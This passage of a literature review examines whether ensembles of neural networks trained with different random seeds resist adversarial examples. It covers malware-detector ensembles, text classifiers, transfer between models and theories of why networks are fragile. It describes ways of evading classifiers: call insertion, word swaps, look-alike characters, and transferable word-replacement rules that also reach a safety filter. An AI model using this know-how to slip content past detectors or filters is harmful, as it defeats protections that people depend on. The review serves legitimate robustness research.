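Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested an ensemble whose members are known to differ only in random choices. The inputs were sequences of program calls rather than text. Program calls are requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Like words, they come from a fixed list (314 in this case), with no small steps between them. The detectors were LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one item at a time, and they judged whether a program was malicious from 140 calls at a time.

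The attacks aimed to make malware look harmless. To keep the malware working, they could insert calls but not remove any. They could insert as many as 93 calls in a window of 140.

Rosenberg and colleagues trained nine malware detectors on the same data, with different starting weights and batches, and averaged their confidence scores. Majority voting gave nearly the same results as averaging. Accuracy on unaltered programs rose from 91.8% for one detector to 92.6% for the ensemble. The researchers then measured how much of the altered malware each system still caught.

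| Attack | Caught by one detector | Caught by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Random insertions | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| Black-box: gradients of a substitute model | 0.01% | 73.0% |
| White-box: gradients of the target detector | 0% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive: knowledge of the ensemble | 0% | 19.7% |

The white-box attacker had full access to a detector but, unlike the adaptive attacker, did not take the defence into account. The 47.9% therefore seems to come from a transfer attack from one detector to the ensemble. If so, the table shows the same pattern as Jia and Liang's results, in which protection shrinks as the attack takes more account of the ensemble. The ensemble still did better against the adaptive attack than a single detector, which was fooled every time.

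But that adaptive attack was crude. It targeted the nine members one after another and put all the inserted calls into the same sequence. It did not search for the calls that would lower the average score most, and a call that lowered one member's score could have raised another's.

The three-model film review from the discussion of averaging shows how such an attack can fail even when the ensemble is vulnerable. Each model starts with a margin of 2.0, and suppose the attacker may now swap only two words. An attack on model 1 would choose swap C, which fools that model by itself. An attack on model 2 would then add swap B, the most damaging swap for that model. Together these swaps leave the average margin at 0.30, so the ensemble is still right and the test counts the review as robust. But swapping A and B instead would lower the average margin to −0.03 and fool the ensemble within the same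 two-word limit.

The 19.7% figure is therefore only an upper bound on the share of malware that the ensemble would catch under the best permitted attack. An attacker who followed the gradient of the average score might have succeeded more often. The experiment does not show whether the true figure is close to 19.7% or close to zero.

Adding more randomness to the training did not help. Rosenberg and colleagues also gave each member its own random sample of the training data, and this ensemble caught 73.0%, 47.9% and 18.2% under the three gradient-based attacks. An ensemble whose members each processed a different part of the sequence did better against the white-box attack, catching 86.3%, but caught only 22.7% under the adaptive one.

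Rosenberg and colleagues argue that partial protection is still worth having because it stops simple attacks and makes stronger ones more laborious. If a detector blocks one piece of malware, its maker may have to spend a lot of time on another. They concede that an attacker with a large stock of malware needs only one success, but consider this case less realistic. It is more plausible for spam, where a sender can try many versions of a message. If an ensemble had an independent 73% chance of stopping each altered version, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of five got through.

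### Dropout during training

Dropout offers another way to test the averaging idea, because a network trained with it behaves somewhat like an average of the partial networks left by the different dropout masks. If averaging removed adversarial examples, dropout should give a network some protection.

Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, compared text classifiers with and without dropout, which switched off half of the units at each training step. The classifiers were LSTMs trained on top of GloVe, a public set of word embeddings. The attack replaced up to 20% of the words in a text with similar ones. On film reviews, it succeeded 95% of the time without dropout and 96.7% with it. On fake-news detection, its success rate fell from 80% without dropout to 76.9% with it. Pal and Tople write that the attack improved with dropout, but this is true only of the film reviews.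 The two changes are small and go in opposite directions, so dropout probably made little difference.

According to the paper, the attack does not depend on overfitting, meaning memorising accidental details in the training examples. It finds words that the classifier relies on too heavily, such as "Wikileaks" as a sign of fake news. Dropout can spread this reliance over more units, but the network can still learn that the word predicts the label.

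The other experiments gave similar results. Goodfellow and colleagues included dropout and model averaging among the general training methods that do not make networks significantly less vulnerable. The LSTM that Rosenberg and colleagues fooled in every case had been trained with dropout.

### People writing against RoBERTa

People can look for any weakness in a model, whereas automatic attacks try only the kinds of edits their programmers thought of. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write inputs that would fool a model. The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The writers received a passage and a label, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would classify differently. They saw the model's probabilities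 after each attempt and could try again.

The writers composed new statements instead of altering existing ones, so the statements are not quite adversarial examples in the usual sense. But other people checked each statement that fooled the model, and Nie and colleagues kept it for testing only if those checkers confirmed the intended label.

Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds. In round 1, the writers tried to fool a single BERT model. For round 2, they trained several RoBERTa models with different random seeds, using the round 1 data and older datasets. They picked one of these models at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't learn to exploit a particular model's flaws. Round 3 used another set of RoBERTa models, also trained on the round 2 data, and added passages from news, fiction and other sources. They never averaged the models' outputs, so writers had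 to fool only the model picked for that attempt.

The RoBERTa models of round 2 were right on only 19.3% of the test statements from their own round, and those of round 3 on 20.4%, while guessing would give 33%. If the weaknesses had mostly been unique to each model, a statement that fooled one should seldom have fooled the others, and the set as a whole should have scored well. Nie and colleagues conclude that the people who wrote the statements had found weaknesses of the whole model class.

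The score is low partly because the model that judged each statement got it wrong by definition. Nie and colleagues do not give the number of models, but if the score is the mean accuracy of M models, those that did not judge a given statement must have averaged 19.3% × M/(M − 1) accuracy. That is 29% for three models and 21% for ten. So with three or more models, even those that the writer had not just fooled did worse than guessing.

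Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined one randomly chosen RoBERTa model from each of rounds 2 and 3. On statements from its own round, the round 2 model gave the right label an average probability of 0.16 to 0.21, depending on the type of reasoning involved, and the round 3 model gave it 0.20 to 0.25. The round 2 model was also confident. Its predictions had an average entropy below 0.3, on a measure of uncertainty that reaches 1.58 when all three labels are equally likely. If the other models from each round behaved similarly, averaging their probabilities would usually have produced the same wrong answer.

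Models outside the set also scored poorly on the statements from round 2. A RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained only on the older inference datasets scored 25.4%, and a BERT model with the same training scored 28.9%. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the statements themselves or from weaknesses that these models share regardless of seed.

The study does not show how much protection the random choice of model gave, because it has no single-model control. Round 1 cannot serve as the control because its test set contains only statements that fooled its one model, so that model scores zero on it. Writers found the later models harder to fool. They produced a confirmed error in 18.3% of examples in round 1 and 8.1% in round 2, and the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. But Nie and colleagues had also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, added training data and raised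 the permitted number of attempts from five to ten. A proper control would have had some of the writers attack one fixed RoBERTa model in the same round, then tested the other models on the resulting examples.

### Tests since 2025

Recent experiments that attack seed ensembles directly appear to be rare, and the closest ones use other kinds of ensemble. The benchmark by Wang and Lin covers seven defences for fine-tuned transformers, including several forms of adversarial training and methods that make models less confident, but no seed ensemble. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that fooling a majority should be harder than fooling one model, but that the members are often vulnerable themselves, which limits the protection they give together.

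*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested majority votes among different spam detectors. A vote among three detectors held up well, but larger ensembles did worse. Their accuracy fell to about 20% when the attack replaced letters with look-alike characters, and to about the same level when it reordered the text. One explanation is that the attacks made each detector wrong more often than right, in which case the jury theorem predicts that adding independent voters makes the majority less accurate. The additional detectors may also have been worse individually.

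*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that process both images and text. When these models combined several image encoders, the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole model. The members of a seed ensemble all follow the same recipe, so the ensemble isn't held back by one unusually weak design, but it also can't rely on an unusually strong one.

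The computation required may be one reason why direct attacks on text ensembles are uncommon. TextFooler queries the model repeatedly for every text to find out which words matter most, and each query to an ensemble means running every member. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which studies explanations for a different kind of text ensemble, describes this search as "computationally challenging". It therefore used the base model to find the important words and assumed that they would also matter to the ensemble. To compensate, it dropped TextFooler's check that the altered sentence stays similar to the original. Because the important words were chosen using the base model, the test is partly a transfer attack, so it too gives only an upper bound on robustness.

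### How large the benefit is

For the experiments with a single-model comparison, the table shows the benefit of ensembling as the ensemble's score under attack minus the score of one model attacked directly. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy for the digits, F1 for the questions, and the share of malware caught for the program calls.

| Experiment | Attack built on one model | Attack built on the ensemble |
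|---|---|---|
| Digits, 12 networks | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Match-LSTM, AddSent | +6.1 | +2.1 |
| BiDAF, AddSent | +3.1 | −0.1 |
| Match-LSTM, AddAny | +46.5 | +4.1 |
| BiDAF, AddAny | +41.6 | −2.1 |
| Match-LSTM, AddCommon | not reported | +12.1 |
| BiDAF, AddCommon | not reported | +10.9 |
| Program calls, 9 networks | +47.9 | +19.7 |

Under direct attack, the benefit of ensembling ranges from about −2 to +4 points in five of the eight comparisons. It is larger in the other three, where the search either could use only common words or did not target the average score. Part of the benefit in the question-answering tests comes from the ensembles' higher accuracy before any attack, a difference of 4.0 points for Match-LSTM and 4.5 for BiDAF.

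Humans scored 79.5 under AddSent, while the five single models averaged 36.3. Ensembling raised that average by half a point, which closed about one eightieth of the gap.

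## How often an attack on one text model works on another

Few researchers have attacked a text ensemble directly, but many have built adversarial examples on one text model and tried them on another. The few measurements between copies of a model that differ only in their random seed suggest that more than half of these examples also work on the second copy. They would rarely do so if separately trained copies had mostly different weaknesses. The examples that fail on the second copy are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

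### Measuring transfer

The usual measure is the fooling rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the number of adversarial examples that fool both the source model, on which the attacker built them, and the target model, divided by the number that fool the source model. If 200 examples fool the source and 90 of them also fool the target, the rate is 45%.

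This definition ignores whether the target classified the original texts correctly. If it had already misclassified 20 of the 200 texts and still gets them wrong after the attack, the attack caused only 70 errors on the other 180, or 39%.

A target that is bad at the task can also make transfer look rare. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested examples built on BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers against Llama Guard 2, a safety filter built from a large language model. On Jigsaw, a collection of rude and offensive comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% transferred. But the study counted a transfer only if the filter had classified the original comment correctly, and the filter recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic ones, so few of those could count. On hate speech, which the filter does cover, 31% to 42% of the toxic examples transferred.

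Transfer rates between architectures should also be compared with the rate between models that differ only in their random seed. Suppose 40% of the adversarial examples built on one model fool a model with a different architecture, while 60% fool a second copy of the source model trained with a different seed. Then 40 of the 60 percentage points lost between architectures come from randomness in training, and 20 come from the change of architecture. The seed-only rate is also the relevant one for an ensemble whose members differ only in seed.

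### Sixty-three classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) published the first systematic study of how attacks transfer between text classifiers, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 kinds of model and compared them, varying one factor at a time.

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | LSTM (18 models), BiLSTM (18), CNN (24), BERT family (3) |
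| Tokenization | words, characters, or both |
| Word embeddings | random at the start, or one of the public sets GloVe, word2vec, fastText and ELMo |
| Depth | 1, 2 or 4 layers, and also 6 for CNNs |

A BiLSTM processes text in both directions, and a CNN detects patterns in short runs of words. The BERT family consists of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact version of BERT.

The texts were news items classified by topic and film reviews classified by sentiment. Both attacks replace words with similar ones. PWWS chooses which words to replace by how much the classifier relies on them and how much the best substitute lowers the probability of the correct label. GA, a genetic algorithm, keeps a collection of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones.

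Tokenization affected transfer most, followed by architecture, embeddings and depth, perhaps because tokenization determines how a word swap changes the model's input. A word-level model receives an unrelated vocabulary entry, or an "unknown" symbol if the substitute is rare, while a character-level model may still receive familiar letter patterns. Members of a seed ensemble share all four factors, so attacks should transfer between them at close to the highest rate.

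Yuan and colleagues also tested which words the models relied on, by replacing each word of a news item with the "unknown" symbol and measuring how far the correct label's log-probability fell. In a sentence about the computer maker HP's earnings, most models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and most were affected by the same substitution, "depot" for "Storage". An attack that finds the weak words of one such model has therefore found those of most others. The BERT-family models relied on a wider spread of words, and character-based models showed yet another pattern, which may be why adversarial examples built on either kind transferred less.

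### The rate between two seeds

Two LSTMs in the study may differ in tokenization, embeddings and depth, so the average for pairs within one architecture is not the base rate. Yuan and colleagues show their average base rate only as a line in a chart, but they also published a grid of rates for every combination of source and target. The diagonal of the grid gives each configuration's rate against itself. These rates are much lower than the 100% that would result if source and target were the same network. Yuan and colleagues presumably compared copies trained with different seeds, although they do not say so.

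| Configuration, all with word tokens | Rate against itself |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM, fastText, 1 layer | 53% |
| BiLSTM, fastText, 2 layers | 69% |
| BiLSTM, fastText, 4 layers | 54% |
| CNN, fastText, 1 layer | 69% |
| CNN, word2vec, 4 layers | 67% |

The mean of these five is 62%. On this reading, changing only the seed stops about two in five adversarial examples, which somewhat supports the private-quirks hypothesis.

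An attack on one BERT model may work more often on others fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. *EFSG* (2020) used an evolutionary search to write sentences that one fine-tuned BERT wrongly accepted, then tried them on four others that differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning. The four models misclassified about 99% of the inputs when judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and 97% when judging whether two sentences mean the same. The paper also reports that about 40% and 60% of inputs, respectively, "fool" the other models, which is apparently a stricter standard than a wrong answer. These inputs are new sentences rather than altered ones, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

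Much of the difference between 62% and 99% could come from how far each attack goes. Word-substitution attacks usually stop as soon as the source model makes a mistake, which leaves the text just past that model's decision boundary. A second copy of the model with a slightly different boundary may still classify the text correctly, so a moderate transfer rate can mean that the attack stopped early. The evolutionary search went much further, since on the grammar task the other models gave its sentences an average score of almost 1 for the wrong answer.

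The rate also depends on whether the attacker changes the text itself or the numbers inside the network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains this with two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns a text x into internal features φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second rotates both the features and the weights by Q:

(Qw) · (Qφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

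Any change to the text affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the text always transfers. But suppose the attacker instead shifts the first network's features by a length d in the direction −w, which lowers that network's output by d times the length of w. The same shift lowers the second network's output by only cos θ times as much, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. With many dimensions and a random rotation, cos θ is close to zero. If the members of an ensemble learned their own embeddings from scratch, comparing their gradients in embedding space could therefore understate their shared weaknesses, so it is safer to test whether actual word changes transfer between them.

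### How far models with different seeds agree

Measuring how often models agree on inputs that weren't designed to fool a particular model also shows what random seeds change. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and fine-tuned each result five times per task. They could then compare pairs of models that share pretrained weights, as in an ordinary fine-tuned ensemble, with pairs pretrained separately.

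| Share of inputs with the same answer | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Language inference, ordinary examples | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| Language inference, shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The last row uses examples from HANS, a test set aimed at a common shortcut. Many inference models predict that a statement follows from a passage if the two share most of their words. "The judge behind the lawyer smiled" contains every word of "The lawyer smiled" but does not imply it.

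Changing the pretraining seed lowered agreement by 6.4 points on these examples and by 3.5 on ordinary ones, although in relative terms disagreement rose by about half in all three rows. Accuracy on the HANS examples varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds, so chance differences in pretraining evidently affect how strongly a model relies on the shortcut. An ensemble of separately pretrained models should therefore be more varied than one fine-tuned from a single set of weights. Even so, two separately pretrained models gave the same answer, right or wrong, on more than four fifths of these examples.

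### Why a direct attack succeeds where transfer fails

Direct attacks on ensembles succeed so often, even though about two in five examples fail to transfer between seeds, because a direct attack needs only one edit that works on the ensemble. The transfer rate covers only the edits that an attacker happened to choose for one model.

Suppose an attacker may alter a text in 50 ways. Ten of these edits fool model A and ten fool model B, including two that fool both with the same wrong label. An attacker who sees only A and picks one of its ten at random has a 20% chance of fooling B. If every text in the test set is like this, the transfer rate is 20%. But an attacker who can query the average of A and B will find one of the two shared edits, so the ensemble's robust accuracy is zero.

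An attack that fails to transfer may still come close to succeeding. In the earlier film review, swaps A and B left model 3 narrowly right, so they would count as a failed transfer to model 3, although the averaged answer was already wrong. Jia and Liang's word searches against BiDAF showed how far transfer and direct attacks can differ in practice.

### Attacks built on several models

An attacker without access to the target can look for shared weaknesses by building adversarial examples on several other models at once. Yuan and colleagues searched their 63 models for small sets that would yield examples able to fool the rest. There are about 550 million possible sets of seven, too many to test, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidate sets step by step. Examples built on the best sets fooled almost all the other models.

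The search mostly chose varied sets. For news topics and the PWWS attack, the best set of four was an LSTM with ELMo embeddings, a BiLSTM with GloVe, a CNN with fastText, and RoBERTa. Every set of six or seven included RoBERTa and none included BERT or ALBERT, whereas the sets a human expert picked for comparison included BERT from size four upwards. Perhaps RoBERTa already covered the weaknesses of these related models. The models in the chosen sets differ far more than the members of a seed ensemble do, yet they shared enough weaknesses for joint examples to work on models outside the set.

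Yuan and colleagues used such examples to derive word-replacement rules, each pairing a word with a substitute that tends to mislead many models. Anyone can apply these rules without access to any model, and they transferred strongly across the different networks. The researchers propose using them to find biases in datasets. The rules are a problem for ensembles because an attack that uses no information about a model's weights cannot depend on its random seed. If a rule works on most models of a given kind, it will probably also work on their average.

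A newer benchmark shows a similar effect without a joint search. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which choose among options supplied with each question. They collected altered texts, favouring those that fooled more of six models, and tested the resulting 141 texts on 24 other models. All 24 made errors, and the most robust was wrong on 11.4% of the altered texts that applied to it. However, altered images that they optimised against three models together transferred only weakly to many other models.

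### Measurements since 2025

Lan and colleagues also measured transfer before this selection. They built 10,093 altered inputs using one decision model, Jev, and tried them unchanged on five others. Two large language models checked whether the original answer was still right after each alteration. For each model, the table shows how many originally correct answers became wrong under at least one alteration.

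| Model | All alterations | Alterations that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (source) | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

The attack's average success rate on the other models is about two thirds of its rate on Jev before the check and about half afterwards. Faulty alterations inflate transfer because an edit that changes the right answer should change every good model's answer. On one task, choosing the passage relevant to a query, alterations overturned 69% to 95% of the other models' right answers, but only 7% to 23% when they had to pass the check. These percentages include alterations that failed on Jev, so they aren't fooling rates as Gu and colleagues define them. The study also lacks a second copy of Jev trained with another seed, which would be needed to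 separate the effects of model design from random variation in training.

Transfer varies a great deal with the task. In 2021, *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* tested examples built against a BiLSTM on BERT, and examples built against BERT on a BiLSTM. With the paper's own attack, the target model misclassified 21% to 23% of the altered film reviews, 36% to 41% of single sentences from reviews, and 41% to 50% of natural language inference examples. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) also found more transfer in inference than in text classification. Attacks on long reviews may transfer less because a long review offers more ways to fool a model, so the one the attacker chose is less likely to work on a second model.

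Some recent attacks transfer far more often. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used language models to write natural-sounding adversarial texts, then tested them on two large models that had not been used to design them. The texts' success rate was 82% to 100% against Llama-3-70B on five tasks, including spam and hate-speech detection, and 68% to 100% against GPT-4o. Given the results of Lan and colleagues, it is unclear how many of these texts still deserve their original label.

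Evidence on how tokenization affects transfer is now mixed. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) attacked models that match program code to a query. Its alterations raised the similarity score in over 95% of cases across pairs of models, even when the target's vocabulary was much larger than the source's. But any rise in the score counted as success, which is easier to achieve than changing a classifier's answer.

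Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, compared models built on a single pretrained network, which therefore share a tokenizer. Five differently fine-tuned versions lost nearly the same share of right answers, 34.9% to 36.2%, when invisible or unusual characters disrupted the text. Inserted instructions, by contrast, succeeded between 3.1% and 59.3% of the time, depending on the version. Fine-tuning can apparently remove a weakness to instructions much more easily than one that enters through the tokenizer. Retraining one version with a new seed changed the attacks' success by an average of only 1.1 points across 13 attack families. The two copies were thus about equally vulnerable, but they may not have failed on the same texts.

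### Judging a defence by its transfer rate

A high transfer rate shows that an ensemble is vulnerable, because the ensemble gets every transferred example wrong. A low rate may reflect robustness, but it may also occur because the source model is too different from the ensemble, the attack stopped too early, or the ensemble got few of the original inputs right.

Comparing a transfer attack with a direct attack on the same target helps show whether a low transfer rate reflects a robust target or a poor choice of source model. Gu and colleagues describe a measure that divides the change in the target's output under an attack built on the source by the change under an attack built on the target itself. If 40% of examples transfer and a direct attack succeeds 45% of the time, the target resists both fairly well. If 40% transfer but a direct attack succeeds every time, the low transfer rate shows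 only that the attacker started from the wrong model.

Transfer rates between pairs of members don't determine how often an attack will fool an ensemble either. Suppose there are two labels, and 62% of the examples that fool one member also fool any given other member. In a majority vote of three, an example that fools the first member has to fool only one of the other two. At least 62% of these examples will therefore fool the ensemble, and 86% will if the other two members err independently. A very large ensemble could be fooled by every example, if each one fools 62% of the members, or by only about a quarter of them, if those fool every member and the rest fool just under half.

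Transfer rates are most useful when the attacker has no access to the ensemble, including its answers. Even then, testing with examples from one source model is too lenient, because the attacker can craft examples using several models or use replacement rules that work on most of them.

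## Explanations that point to how networks are built and trained

If adversarial examples arise from the architecture or training method that all members of a seed ensemble share, training with a new seed should leave most of the weakness in place. Researchers have blamed the nearly linear behaviour of networks, the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, and the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. These explanations lead to different predictions about ensembles, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from images or artificial data.

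### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the score changes by w · η:

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If the attacker can change each input value by at most ε, the score rises most when every value moves by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n input values and weights of average size m, this raises the score by εmn. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

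If ε is 0.01 and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, each value shifts the score by 0.001. Ten values shift it by 0.01, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit shift it by 0.78, and the 15,360 embedding coordinates of a 20-token text would shift it by 15.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they would typically shift the digit's score by only about 0.03. This may be why training on random noise did not help in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, where the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits.

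These figures exaggerate the effect of dimension because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the shift grows with √n, so going from 784 to 15,360 values multiplies the shift by 4.4 instead of 20.

In text, the closest equivalent to many small pixel changes is many word swaps that each do little harm. In a 200-word review, 40 swaps that each lower the margin by 0.05 would remove a margin of 2.0 if their effects add up.

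### Why different networks make the same mistake

Purely linear classifiers would gain nothing from ensembling models trained with different random seeds. Logistic regression usually has a single best set of weights for a given dataset, so training it fully with twelve seeds gives nearly identical models. Linear classifiers are also easy to fool. One that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the digits wrong after Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.25.

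"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggested that deep networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. The paper tested this by building adversarial digits against a maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, and giving them to two simpler models. One was softmax regression, which is linear, and the other was a shallow RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point.

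When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of their joint errors, and with softmax regression in 53.6%. Picking evenly at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, though the true chance level is probably higher because networks predict some wrong digits more often than others. Softmax regression's agreement with the maxout network was 30 points higher than the RBF network's, which supports the linear explanation.

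Across all the examples that fooled the maxout network, not just those that fooled both models, softmax regression gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time. A shared linear classifier therefore accounts for at most about half of these mistakes, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain them all.

If this explanation is right, ensembles whose members differ only in their random seed should fail, as the twelve digit networks did, and changing the type of unit should matter more than changing the seed. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered to fool it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues found deep versions hard to train.

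### Networks are less linear than the explanation assumes

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity directly. They used image classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and its gradient changes abruptly from one region to the next. Their program finds every such change along a straight line between two inputs.

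They applied it to lines from an image to its adversarial version, made with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The lines crossed many regions, usually more than lines of equal length in random directions did. If the network were linear around the image, both ends of each line would lie in the same region. The gradients along the lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

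Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the explanation doesn't require strict linearity, since the attack works as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. The 250% figure suggests that the gradient does not. But a gradient that kept its direction and grew to 3.5 times its length would also differ by 250%, and that would only help the attacker. Measuring direction alone would be more informative.

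The same study found that robustly trained networks crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input. These networks are more linear than ordinary ones yet harder to fool, so excessive linearity cannot fully explain the vulnerability. A perturbation changes the dot product by at most εmn, so the output of a linear function with small weights changes little. This suggests that networks are vulnerable because their outputs change steeply in directions that should not matter, and that linearity only makes those directions easier to find.

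Both studies used images. The explanation is less plausible for text, because a word swap moves an embedding a long way and can cross many regions at once. One could test the explanation by fitting a linear classifier to word counts, choosing word swaps that fool it, and trying those swaps on BERT models fine-tuned on the same reviews with different seeds. If the swaps rarely worked, or worked on different texts for each seed, the linear explanation would fail for text.

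### The solutions that gradient descent prefers

A deep network can represent a robust function, but training may not find it. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent tends towards some more than others. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that this bias can lead to accurate but fragile networks even where robust ones exist. They make these assumptions:

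- The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has one of two labels. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and the random spread around them is limited.
- The network has two layers and uses ReLU units. It can be as wide as one likes.
- Training uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues after the network has classified every training example correctly.

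A robust network for such data has one unit per cluster. Each unit responds only to its own cluster, so an attacker has to overcome only that unit. Suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with no random spread. In the network that Frei and colleagues construct, an attacker starting at a cluster's centre has to move a distance of at least 50 to switch off that cluster's unit.

A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1) and divided by d, also classifies every centre correctly, with a score of 1 or −1. But its score responds to movement along all 100 centres at once, and its gradient has length √(k/d) = 0.1. A step of length 10 therefore reaches the boundary, although the centres are 141 apart. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction of every cluster, much as every pixel changes slightly in the dot-product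 argument.

Gradient flow produces networks with the same flaw. As training continues, the direction of the weights θ approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here y_i is the label, 1 or −1, and N(x_i) is the network's output. There can be many such points, and the starting weights influence which one training approaches. Frei and colleagues prove that the network at every such point is vulnerable to steps of length on the order of √(d/k), provided each label covers a substantial share of the clusters. A robust network would withstand steps on the order of √d.

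The theorem applies to seed ensembles because the damaging step depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, and on the input only through its label. Since the step does not depend on the trained network, the same step fools every member on almost every input, and their average too, however many members there are. Training the members on different samples from the same source would not help either. This is consistent with the results of Rosenberg and colleagues, whose ensemble of malware detectors gained nothing from giving each member its own sample. The word-replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues resemble such a step, since they work on many networks and many texts.

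The theorem does not cover the transformers used for text, which have many layers. An earlier paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), showed the same bias, also in two-layer networks, but only for attacks on the training examples. It left open whether deeper networks or other training algorithms behave differently.

### Feature averaging and finer labels

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent gives every unit on the positive side nearly the same weights, an average of all the positive cluster centres, and does the same on the negative side. The network therefore withstands perturbations only about 1/√k times as large as the best possible network does, where k is the number of clusters. With ten clusters, that is roughly a third as large. Unlike the theorem of Frei and colleagues, the averaging result applies after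 a finite number of training steps.

The proof requires exactly perpendicular cluster centres of equal length, very small starting weights and a fixed second layer. Up to a constant factor, it also requires at least k¹⁰ dimensions, where k is the number of clusters, or ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. These conditions are far from realistic, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

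Finer labels can prevent the averaging. If the network is trained to predict the cluster rather than one of two labels, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier is about as robust as possible. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network to sort the photographs into two groups of five classes and another to predict all ten classes, then converted the second network's predictions into the same two groups. The network trained on ten labels was more accurate under attack.

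A similar experiment would be simple to run on text. A sentiment classifier could be trained to identify what a review praises or criticises, such as the acting, story or music, as well as whether the review is positive. If feature averaging is an important cause of vulnerability, these finer labels should improve robustness more than extra seeds do. If the labels made no difference, that would be evidence against this explanation for text models.

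### A training flaw that averaging can repair

Some effects of training differ between seeds. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points. Gradient descent approaches it very slowly, with an error proportional to 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

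The starting weights determine which side of 0 the boundary lies on and how far away it is. An ensemble can correct this kind of error because it differs between networks. If one network has its boundary at 0.2 and another at −0.2, and their outputs are equally steep, the average of their outputs has its boundary at 0. The smallest damaging step then rises from 0.8 to 1. The gain is only a quarter because each network was already fairly close to the best boundary.

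Smorodinsky and colleagues also describe Min and Vidal's proof that replacing ReLU with a related activation function leads gradient flow to robust solutions on clustered data. The bias towards fragile networks therefore depends on a particular combination of activation function and training method, which all members of a seed ensemble share.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store information. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French", that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but networks can represent more than d features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

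Overlap causes interference. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i is its strength, the network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

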